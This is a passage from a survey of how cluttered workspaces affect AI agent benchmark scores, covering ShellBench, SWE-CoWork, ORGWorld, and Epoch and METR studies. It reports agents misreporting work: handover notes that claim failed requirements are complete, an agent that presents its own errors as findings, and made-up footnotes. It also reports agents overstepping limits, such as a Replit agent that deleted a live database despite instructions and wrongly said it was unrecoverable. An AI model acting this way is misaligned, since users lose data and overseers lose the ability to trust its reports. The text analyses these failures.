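The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has published results for the same tasks in clean workspaces. An agent that meets 60% of the criteria in the full workspace might meet 62% or 85% with only the necessary files. *DuMateBench* varies the clutter around fixed tasks, but its tasks are different from these and it uses far fewer files. A clean version of these workspaces would be fairly easy to build, because the dependency graphs already list the files each task requires. A researcher could copy those files into an empty folder and run the same request.

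Scores on other benchmarks cannot replace this comparison. Tang and colleagues cite best results of 24 to 30% on TheAgentCompany and 47% on OfficeBench, which they consider simplified versions of office work. Both are lower than the best score in their own cluttered workspaces, probably because of older models, different tasks and different grading. Those factors could just as easily have made the scores higher.

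The drop from easy to hard tasks also doesn't measure the effect of clutter, because both use the same five workspaces and so have broadly the same amount of clutter around them. Hard tasks require more steps and more reasoning across files, and some would be hard even without the clutter. Tang and colleagues could argue that dependencies between files are what make office work difficult, and that removing them would leave a different job. That is a good reason to include such tasks, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty a tidier workspace would remove.

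The files are partly artificial. Language models wrote the emails and meeting notes, and the public documents were never one person's working papers. The builders chose which file versions and relations between files to plant, so the workspaces may lack the accidental mess that years of use produce, such as a correction made in the wrong copy and never mentioned. Some models may also have seen the public documents in training. But the requests come from real workflows, experts reviewed the workspaces, and the range of file types is much wider than in most office benchmarks. The scores are therefore better evidence of how well agents do the kinds of work offices need than of how often real clutter would mislead them.

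Grading adds more uncertainty. The LLM judge is Seed-2.0-Lite, from ByteDance's own family of models. ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Code came sixth of the seven models, so there is no obvious sign of favoritism. The criteria are specific yes-or-no statements that experts checked, and the judge has to record the evidence for each decision. But the judge is also instructed to overlook small differences in file names if the content is right, while some of the basic criteria test file names. Whether an agent passes those criteria may depend on whether the judge applies them strictly or follows the instruction to be lenient.

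Another problem is that the instructions require the agent's final reply to contain only a list of the files it has produced. An agent that noticed conflicting northern totals could therefore mention them in the summary but not in a message to the manager.

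## Benchmarks set in personal computers, offices and simulated companies

*Workspace-Bench* is one of several recent tests that have an agent work with accumulated material. Others use one person's files and accounts, the documents of a professional project, or the records of a whole company and simulated colleagues who answer questions. Top scores on these tests range from under 8% to over 70%, and much of that variation probably has little to do with how messy the files are.

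### Personal computers

For *HippoCamp* (2026), Yang, Tian and colleagues interviewed more than 100 people and selected some whose files showed consistent habits over a long period. They combined those files to create the computers of three fictional owners: a student who creates content, a legal executive and a senior financial analyst. Together the computers hold over 2,000 files (42.4 GB), including images, video and audio. The agent gets a question and full access to one owner's files, but no access to the web.

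Some of the 581 questions ask for a recorded fact, such as which class a set of notes on the maximum flow problem comes from. Others, which Yang and colleagues call profiling questions, require the agent to infer something about the owner. To plan a particular afternoon, for example, the agent has to combine the calendar with the owner's routines and stated preferences. The best commercial model answered 48.3% of the profiling questions correctly.

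Because annotators had recorded the steps and evidence behind each answer, the team could see where agents went wrong. Agents had trouble with long searches, but their main problems were misinterpreting images, audio and other formats, which tidier folders would not fix, and failing to tie answers to the right evidence.

*HippoCamp* uses real files, but its team removed system-generated ones, looked for contradictions in dates and meaning, and made small edits where it saw no alternative. The benchmark therefore probably contains fewer conflicting records than the original disks did. It is better evidence about the variety of files than about old versions of them, and the models it tested in April 2026 are now out of date.

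Jang and colleagues built a simulated computer for the fictional Michael Scott, on which agents have to carry out actions as well as answer questions. One task is to send Pam $100 after checking that she is among his contacts. Another is to use a spreadsheet to rank the people he pays each month. The agent sees screenshots, can click, type and run commands, and has at most 100 turns. The main score is strict completion, and tasks have an average of 6.5 criteria.

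Claude Opus 4.6 solved 55.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3%. With partial credit, they scored 81.8% and 54.1%. On tasks that span seven or more applications, Opus 4.6 solved 36% and GPT-5.5 solved 4.5%. Jang and colleagues write that personalization stresses an assistant most on such tasks, but an assistant would also have more chances to fail at them on a tidy computer. Both models are several releases old, so current ones may well do better.

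*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has results for much newer models. The team grouped about 10.5 million requests to personal assistants into clusters and wrote a scenario for each of 233 common clusters. Developers then built workspaces and tasks around these scenarios. The requests in the final 100 tasks are short, with a median of 43 words, and the agent starts with a median of 188 files, such as emails, receipts, chat logs and saved web pages. Koc (2026) writes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that most tasks include a complication, such as outdated records, similar-looking accounts or malicious instructions.

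In one task, the user wants one restaurant for a dinner for four, a note explaining why the closest alternatives don't work, and the names of the files used to determine the budget and timing. The workspace has 180 files in 11 folders. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open until 22:00, but an email confirms that it is booked for a private event that evening. Another restaurant has two branches, and the available reservation is at the more distant one. According to a group chat, one guest avoids shellfish, another avoids sesame oil, and the host has to be back online by 8:45.

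Across 12 models and five harnesses, 522 of 531 attempts recommended the right restaurant, so even the weaker models were rarely misled by the outdated page or the wrong branch on this task. But only 152 attempts passed, because 331 failed solely for not naming the files that supported the decision. This was a real mistake, since the request had asked for those names, but it was less serious than sending four people to a closed restaurant. *ShellBench* grades both mistakes the same because it counts only strict completion.

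On average across the harnesses, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9%, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4%. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, at 18.8%.

To estimate roughly how much outdated information mattered, Koc and colleagues also rescored the attempts without the criteria about it. Astra's pass rate rose from 62.5% to 70.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 21.1% to 34.8%. Across the 12 models, between about 15% and 22% of each model's failed attempts became passes, so outdated information accounted for a similar share of failures in strong and weak models.

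That share is approximate. Some of the criteria require the agent to mention that a record is out of date, so an agent could ignore an old train booking, plan the trip correctly and still fail. But clutter can also cause failures on other criteria, such as by hiding a file the agent needs. When the team also removed the criteria about naming sources, Astra's pass rate reached 74.7%, so about a quarter of its attempts failed for other reasons.

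Many agents seem to have lost information after finding it. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that 51% of failures involved leaving something out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the missing information. By those figures, agents left out information they had found in about 44% of all failures. The article counts 13 models instead of 12, so its figures may come from a different version of the analysis. Some of these failures would probably also occur in a clean folder, but others might not, because an agent that has read fewer files has less to keep track of.

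Some mistakes were more serious, such as recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts at a task about freight charges. A populated workspace also contains information that the agent should use but not repeat. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a clinic appointment, but the agent must not mention the entry in its reply. Of all the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed a safety criterion.

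The scores also depend on repetition and grading. Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts but only 48.8% on all three. Part of that difference may come from the LLM judge, which gave both a pass and a fail to 6 of 40 unchanged submissions in a separate check. Human annotators disagreed with 12 of the 198 passes they checked and 16 of the 80 fails, so the published pass rates could be too high or too low.

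Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average in the test, though it led the next one by only 0.01 points. Harness averages ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%, whereas in *DuMateBench*, harnesses running the same model lost anywhere from 2 to 20 points as clutter increased. Koc and colleagues did not vary the amount of clutter, so the two results can both be true.

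### Professional projects

APEX-Agents sets its tasks in banking, consulting and law. Koc and colleagues describe it as 480 tasks in "file-rich worlds", with an LLM judge grading against rubrics. Each task folder reportedly holds about 166 files, close to the median in *ShellBench*.

Scores on APEX-Agents have risen quickly. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares nine models and gives Claude Opus 5.5 a 73.5, up from 61.3 for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's models improved less, from 55.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.0 for GPT-6.1 Sol. These are presumably averages over single attempts. The benchmark's stricter measure, which counts a task only if the agent passes it in all eight attempts, would give lower scores.

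Four of the nine models also appear in *ShellBench*, and their order is quite different there:

| Model | APEX-Agents | *ShellBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.2 | 39.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60.0 | 61.4 |

The two OpenAI models come last on APEX-Agents and first on *ShellBench*. This suggests that the benchmarks do not both mainly measure how well agents cope with cluttered folders, because they should then rank these models in roughly the same order. The criteria about sources and outdated information do not explain the reversal, because without them Astra (74.7%) and Sol (73.4%) still beat Opus 5.5 (64.1%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (59.5%).

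Other explanations are possible. The judge in *ShellBench* is GPT-6.1 Sol, which might give higher scores to models from its own developer, although Claude Fable 5.2 scored within a point of Astra. The team also ran draft tasks on Sol and Opus 5.5 to check the tasks' difficulty, which could have affected which ones it kept. Or financial and legal analysis may require different skills from personal errands, in which case the type of work matters more than the clutter that both benchmarks share.

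AA-Briefcase, released in June 2026, also covers professional projects but uses far more material, with thousands of sources, some of which contradict each other.

### Simulated companies

In a company, some of the information an agent needs may not be in any file. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives programming agents 101 assignments, each in a different real code repository. Normal programming benchmarks supply a finished description of the problem, but here, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, the agent gets a handoff note of just over 200 words and joins a company with 26 simulated colleagues, a project board, versioned documents, chat histories and old code submissions. On average, six colleagues hold requirements that the agent has to ask about.

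The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave a handover note. On average, the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. Hidden tests check the new features, and an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% of the tests for new features but completed only seven of the 101 assignments. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests and completed only eight assignments. None of the other nine models completed more than one. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, so it obtained barely 2% of the requirements they held.

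Xuan also reports a control in which Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, received all the requirements at the start. Each model's test pass rate rose by about 16 percentage points, which is a fair estimate of what they lost by having to collect the requirements themselves. But neither completed any more assignments. Astra still failed about a fifth of the tests, and a single failed test is enough to fail an assignment.

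Strict completion rates can fail to show how much scattered information hurts an agent's performance when the rest of the job is very hard. If an agent must meet 20 independent requirements to complete an assignment, raising its chance of meeting each one from 63% to 79% would still leave it completing fewer than one assignment in 100.

The detailed analysis of Opus 5.5 suggests that it was better at choosing whom to ask than at following up. It sent an average of 93% of its first questions to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never returned to the question. Of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, 56% failed in the implementation even though the agent had the requirement.

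Opus's handover notes were also unreliable. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 (31%) failed their tests. In a real company, a manager who trusted such notes could discover the failures much later.

One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the simulated colleagues. Real colleagues might volunteer information or chase an unanswered question, which would help an agent that forgets to follow up. They might also answer more slowly, more vaguely or incorrectly.

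*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) covers a wider range of office work. Each of its 56 simulated companies gives the agent a nine-hour workday with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine requests while advancing a project that involves several departments and includes some work that only colleagues can do. New events arrive during the day, so the agent has to change its priorities without forgetting earlier duties.

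Software checks the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A workday counts as solved only if the agent completes every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 31 (55.4%). Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%.

The weaker models may still do most of the work correctly, despite the wide spread in scores. If a day had ten independent responsibilities, an agent that handled each one correctly 85% of the time would get all ten right on about 20% of days. At 96.5%, it would do so on about 70%. Strict scoring can therefore make a fairly small improvement in reliability look like a large gain in ability, and it may well be a large gain for an employer who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

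*ORGWorld* seems to test whether an agent can keep track of changing obligations more than whether it can sort through old drafts. Fable's result therefore shows that a current model can often get through a complicated simulated workday, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle four versions of a sales spreadsheet.

### Why scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare

Two of these benchmarks came out within three weeks of each other. Both surround the agent with company records and simulated colleagues, and both require complete success, yet the best result is 7.9% on one and 69.6% on the other:

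| Benchmark | What the agent finds on arrival | What counts as success | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HippoCamp* | One of three owners' files, over 2,000 in all | Correct answer to a profiling question | 48.3% |
| *MYPCBENCH* | 17 web applications and a home folder | Every criterion | 55.4% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| *ShellBench* | A median of 188 files | Every criterion | 62.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| APEX-Agents | About 166 files | Criteria in a rubric | 73.5 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
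| *SWE-CoWork* | A code repository, company records and 26 colleagues | Every test | 7.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *ORGWorld* | Nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues | Every responsibility, with no prohibited action | 69.6% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The tasks in *SWE-CoWork* and *ORGWorld* are different, and writing 3,000 lines of correct code is hard in any workspace, so the ninefold gap in this table is clearly not a measure of how messy their companies are. Readers are more likely to mistake a gap for a difference in messiness when one benchmark is presented as the realistic successor to another.

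The original OSWorld has 369 tasks on real computer desktops, each with its own grading script. When OSWorld 2.0 came out in June 2026, the best agents scored about 83% on the original and about 21% on the new version. Realism may not account for all of the 62-point gap.

But the new tasks are also longer, differ in content and are scored differently. Length alone could account for a gap of this size. Suppose an agent completes 83% of short tasks, and each long task consists of eight such tasks in a row with independent chances of success. The agent would then complete about 23% of the long tasks, even if the workspace were no messier. This does not prove that length caused the drop, but it shows that comparing the two scores cannot separate the effect of length from that of mess.

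The gap also appears to have shrunk within about two months. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported in August that Sai, an agent from Simular, had reached 73% and that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 62.57%. If these figures use the same scoring as the 21%, agents have closed most of the gap while the desktops stayed the same. But the newer figures could include partial credit, and Cross's article links to the website of the original OSWorld. They are therefore weaker evidence of progress than the APEX-Agents scores, which come from one report comparing successive models on the same benchmark.

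*ORGWorld* also suggests that the best current models have moved well ahead of most others at sustained office work. *SWE-CoWork* shows no similar advance yet. Even with complete instructions, the leading models finished fewer than one in twelve of its assignments.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) estimates the effect of surrounding material more fairly, by keeping the company and the task the same. It uses a pharmaceutical company reconstructed from a real firm's historical data. For each task, experts selected files from the company to make a small environment, much as benchmark builders usually do. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria in these environments, and 68.0% when they worked with everything the employee in question could see.

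The 8.7-point drop comes closer to measuring the difficulty hidden by selecting materials than any gap between two separate benchmarks does. It is large enough to matter but much smaller than the gap between the two versions of OSWorld. It may combine several effects, because the full set of materials gives an agent more to search through and more chances to pick the wrong document.

In the same experiment, scores on the clean test depended on who chose the files. Two experts independently selected files for each task, and switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average. An agent could gain or lose several points because only one expert included a helpful memo.

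## Agents observed on real work

Researchers built, rebuilt or selected every workspace described so far to test agents in it. Real jobs come with whatever mess people have left behind, and there is no clean copy for comparison. When an agent fails at a real job, the cause may be the files, an unwritten standard, background knowledge the agent never received, or the length of the job.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

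Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has been trying to hand its own work to agents. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the first attempt, in February 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher there, picked three tasks that Epoch's staff had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying without success to get an agent to do it.

Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article, and Ho gave it about forty comments but still preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied an article into the publishing platform Substack but made up the footnotes.

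Cluttered files had little effect on these results. Ho supplied the paper and the original web page for the first task, and the survey results for the second. He thought the article's main problems were weak data analysis and charts, and the model's limited knowledge of how he likes articles written. The third task involved a software quirk: footnotes are lost when text is copied from Google Docs, so someone has to add them by hand.

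In a larger test that followed in October, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and received about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

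In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart with too much information. Tidier folders would not have prevented either mistake, because Astra chose the token limit itself and Fable failed to pick up a standard that the examples illustrated.

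The 65% is slightly low as a measure of Epoch's work, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could now usually do on the first try. Epoch has partly automated that step. If all tasks count equally, adding it back as a twelfth task with a full score would raise the average to about 68%.

By November the two companies had released newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another test of six models. Epoch graded the work by hand, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

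That gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from 166 for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's model rose from 169 to about the same level. Both companies' models gained on the index between the two rounds, but only Anthropic's improved on Epoch's jobs, assuming that the tasks and grading stayed much the same.

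Chance could account for part of the 17-point gap. If the November round again had 11 tasks, and the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then probably not be due to chance alone, but the true gap could still be as small as 5 points or as large as 30.

The workspace alone can't explain the gap either, because both models worked under the same conditions, though one may have made better use of what it had. On research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. All of these weaknesses could appear even in a folder with two files. The models did best on well-defined jobs, and two Claude models matched a contractor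 at analyzing a data center.

A new account with a new employee's materials is also probably much tidier than the drive of someone who has worked at Epoch for five years. The test therefore comes closer to real work in a fairly clean workspace than in a messy one. Its low scores show how far an agent can fall short of an employer's standard before old drafts and duplicates make the work harder. Another employer might have accepted some of the work that Epoch's staff would send back.

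### METR's messiness ratings

METR asked in 2025 whether the messiness of real work would limit agents' performance. It measures models by their time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues defined as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder than a test. These included whether a mistake was irreversible, whether the environment changed during the task, whether the agent had to seek out information, and whether the instructions left the scoring unclear. A task's messiness score was the number of properties that applied to it. The average was about 3, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score at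 least 9.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length would predict, with a success rate about eight percentage points lower for each additional property that made a task messy. But success rates rose over time about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones.

This result is encouraging, but it covers only the low end of the messiness scale, and the models are long out of date. METR's definition of messiness also covers much more than clutter. Of the properties above, only the need to seek out information has much to do with how someone keeps their files. A negotiation with a rival who adapts to the agent's moves could score high even if the agent started with an empty folder, while the sales summary with its four spreadsheets might score fairly low.

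### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

In August 2025, METR published a small study of what automatic tests miss. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to be added to the project. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and code that ignored the project's style.

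In a larger review, published in March 2026, four maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench problems. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate allows for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted.

Most of the gap between passing and merging comes from the grading, because the agent's work and the repository were the same under both measures. The maintainers applied standards that the tests did not check and that the task description may not have mentioned. The hidden tests in Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment on messy code could have missed the same kinds of fault. The condition of the repositories may also have contributed, since they were real and many years old, and an agent is more likely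 to ignore a convention that the code follows only in some places.

The agents in the review did not get a chance to revise rejected patches, which an employee usually would, so the result does not measure how many they could have fixed after a few comments.

### METR's developer trials

METR measured whether agents and other AI tools saved time for people working in their own repositories. In its first trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

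The result is a poor guide to today's agents because most of the developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. It is still useful because they worked in large repositories, which averaged over a million lines of code. METR thought that the repositories' size and unwritten conventions probably contributed to the slowdown. It gave similar weight to the developers' familiarity with their projects, which left less for AI to add, and to the unreliability of the AI's output. The trial didn't include small, tidy repositories for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 19% slowdown came from each cause.

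METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the design. Many developers did not want to work without AI, a sign of how quickly the tools had improved. Between 30 and 50% said they had held back some tasks because METR might assign those tasks to the group without AI. They probably held back the tasks on which AI helped most.

Developers from the first trial took 18% less time on the remaining tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but that these data were weak evidence of how much.

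### Tasks that are hard to score

METR's original tasks soon became too easy for models. Most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks in November, and some that were more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the coding and optimization tasks.

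Agents did less well where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

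Training may explain part of the difference. Developers improve models by rewarding correct results, which is easy when a program can check the answer. It is much harder when nobody can define success precisely or when confirming it takes months, as with choosing a research direction.

Neither of METR's two tasks depends on old drafts or buried folders, so an agent could fail both in a clean sandbox. Real jobs tend to involve both clutter and judgment, while benchmarks with automatic grading tend to leave out both. In Epoch's results and other tests on real jobs, a low score may therefore look like the effect of an untidy workspace when the cause is a kind of task that automatic graders cannot handle.

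### What researchers at OpenAI delegate

The largest set of figures on everyday use comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which examines how the company's researchers use agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished without anyone stepping in 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

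Better models explain only part of the rise in the success rate, because the mix of tasks changed too. Researchers learn which jobs are worth delegating, and if they stop delegating the ones that usually fail, the success rate rises even with the same model. The figures also leave out work that researchers did themselves because they didn't trust an agent with it.

Task length explains some of the failures, though probably not most. Under Ord's simplest model, in which the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent that finished 46% of the shorter tasks would finish about 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents finished 35%. Many of the shorter tasks must therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request or an unsuitable kind of work. Researchers may also have been more selective about the long tasks they delegated.

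The kind of work clearly matters. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Messier code in some parts of the company may explain some of this gap of 54 percentage points, but none of the experiments with added clutter produced an effect nearly that large. OpenAI's researchers also complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

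In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. For each company, he compared the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time in internal use with the length predicted from the same models' benchmark scores. The predictions were too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. He attributes the gap to real work being "far messier".

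This is probably partly right, but the ratio depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Suppose 15% of the tasks that people delegate are impossible or too badly described for anyone to complete. An agent would have to finish 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it might manage only on very short tasks, but it would need to finish only 59% of the rest to reach 50%. The gap does look smaller at the 50% level. OpenAI's agents finished nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and METR's best time horizon was 27 hours, a ratio of roughly ten. This comparison is crude because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that a good part of Naam's figure comes from tasks that agents would fail regardless of length.

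Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections. He also points out that benchmark builders prefer tasks that a program can grade, so they tend to choose clearly defined work. This is the selection problem from the argument about discarded tasks, and it supports his view that benchmarks overstate ability on real work. But "messier" here covers vague goals, missing knowledge, awkward software and clutter, and the companies' figures do not separate them.

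### Longer sessions

Records of real sessions show another difference between tests and use. For *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, the study that also rearranged folders of Treasury documents, Park, Yu and colleagues compared traces from benchmarks with traces from people using Claude Code and Codex. A trace is the step-by-step record of a session:

| Source of the traces | Number of traces | Average tokens | Average steps |
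|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 1,480 | 19,000–43,000 | 8–63 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,480 | 28,000–62,000 | 10–72 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 740 | 23,000–50,000 | 11–62 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 3,200 | 29,000–47,000 | 10–17 |
| TraceLab (real users) | 4,265 | 99,000 | 84 |
| FreeInference (real users) | 14,036 | 140,000 | 87 |

The ranges give the averages for different models. Even the highest benchmark average, 62,000 tokens, is well below both averages for real users. The difference in steps is less consistent, since some models took up to 72 steps on SWE-bench Pro, close to the users' 84.

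The traces do not show that real tasks are two or three times as hard as benchmark tasks, because users tend to give an agent one task after another in the same session, while a benchmark starts a new session for each task. Three benchmark tasks of 40,000 tokens each, done in a row, would produce a trace of 120,000 tokens without any of them being harder.

The stream of tasks can still cause trouble even if the folders are tidy, because the harness resends the whole session at every turn. In the benchmark traces, the agents later used only 27% of the text that their tools returned, and they never used 36% of the tool outputs. By the end of a long session, the model is therefore working with a large amount of leftover material, much of it from earlier tasks.

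If the sales manager asks what is in sales_q3_final and, an hour later, asks for a summary of the corrected figures, the model's input for the second request contains both northern totals. A benchmark that starts every task afresh cannot show whether the agent would use the wrong one.

Park and colleagues found that rereading earlier material accounted for 13 to 30% of the cost in the shortest traces and 53 to 73% in the longest. Benchmark traces with fewer than 25,000 tokens had on average 1.3 independent subtasks going on at any stage, while those with more than 100,000 had 2.7. The researchers did not measure whether long sessions make agents less accurate.

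The traces don't show how untidy the users' files were, because the contents of the tool outputs were removed to protect privacy, leaving only their sizes. The comparison is therefore good evidence that real sessions are longer, but no evidence about old drafts or conflicting versions. The users may also be unusual, since both collections come from people who code with agents.

### Damage to users' data

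During Ho's third task in February, ChatGPT's cursor stopped over the button that would have published the article, with its garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. ChatGPT did not click it, and Ho stepped in. In a sandbox, a click would have counted only as a failed task, because no real subscribers would have received the article.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. On Gupta's Windows computer, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file. According to Gupta's analysis, each file the agent moved took the same new name and overwrote the previous one, so only the last file was left.

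The same month, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also told him the data could not be recovered, but he later recovered it.

Gupta's agent failed to check whether a command had worked, and Lemkin's ignored an instruction while it had access to live data. Clutter was not the main cause of either failure. An agent could make the same mistakes in a clean sandbox, but how much damage they did and whether anybody noticed them would differ.

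A reset undoes any damage an agent does in a sandbox, and the score may not reflect that damage. Suppose the task is to move some files, and the grader checks whether they are in the new folder. An agent that gives up and leaves the files in place gets the same failing score as one that destroys them, although a user could simply repeat the request in the first case and might lose years of work in the second. If the agent deletes something unrelated to the task, the grader may not detect it, and a sandbox that holds only the task's own files has nothing unrelated to delete.

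Messy workspaces probably make such accidents more likely, because an agent that tidies up may mistake the only copy of a file for a duplicate. In the manager's folders, deleting the three spreadsheets not called "final" would seem sensible but would destroy the corrected figures. However, neither case shows this happening, and finding out how often it does would require an experiment with valuable-looking files.

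Cases like these cannot show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without any. People are far more likely to publish an account of a lost database than of an uneventful session, but some losses also go unreported, and a user may not notice for months that an old file is missing. Both products and the models behind them have also changed a great deal since 2025.

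The rate of damage would be hard to measure with ordinary benchmarks, even if they checked for it. If an agent destroys something important in one session out of 10,000, a benchmark with 100 tasks and three attempts at each would have only a 3% chance of recording even one case. A company with 1,000 employees who each run ten sessions a day would have about one case a day.

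## How to measure the effect of mess, and what reduces it

A company can run a paired test on its own files by making a clean copy of the workspace, since real jobs don't come with one.

### Building the two copies

The researcher first takes a snapshot of the workspace so that every run starts from the same files, then writes the tasks and lists the files each one needs. The clean copy holds only those files, with their original names and folders. Moving them into a single folder would mix the effect of the layout with the effect of the clutter.

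Some files are hard to classify as necessary or clutter. In the sales example, the agent needs the finance department's email when it must choose among four spreadsheets, but not when the clean copy contains only the right one. Keeping the email in both copies is safer, because the copies then differ only in the wrong spreadsheets and other clutter. Experts can also disagree about which files a task needs, and in *WorkWorlds* their choices changed the scores. Two people should therefore choose the files separately and settle their differences before any agent runs.

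The clean and messy copies of the workspace must lead to the same correct answer. To check this, the researcher can have people who haven't seen the reference answer do the task, some in each copy. If a careful person can't determine the correct answer in the messy copy, the researcher should repair the task or drop it from both.

For *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 200 strictly matched pairs of programming tasks from 50 code repositories. The two tasks in a pair share the same automatic completion check and differ in a single fact, which determines whether a precaution, such as a backup, is necessary. The researchers always state this fact as a description ("this is the final version"), never as an order, so the agent has to infer whether the precaution is needed. The paper studies excessive caution, but a researcher could use the same method to add one outdated spreadsheet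 to a workspace and change nothing else.

The agent then attempts every task several times in each copy, with the same request, tools and limits. Alternating between the copies is better than finishing one first, because a provider might change the model partway through.

### A worked example

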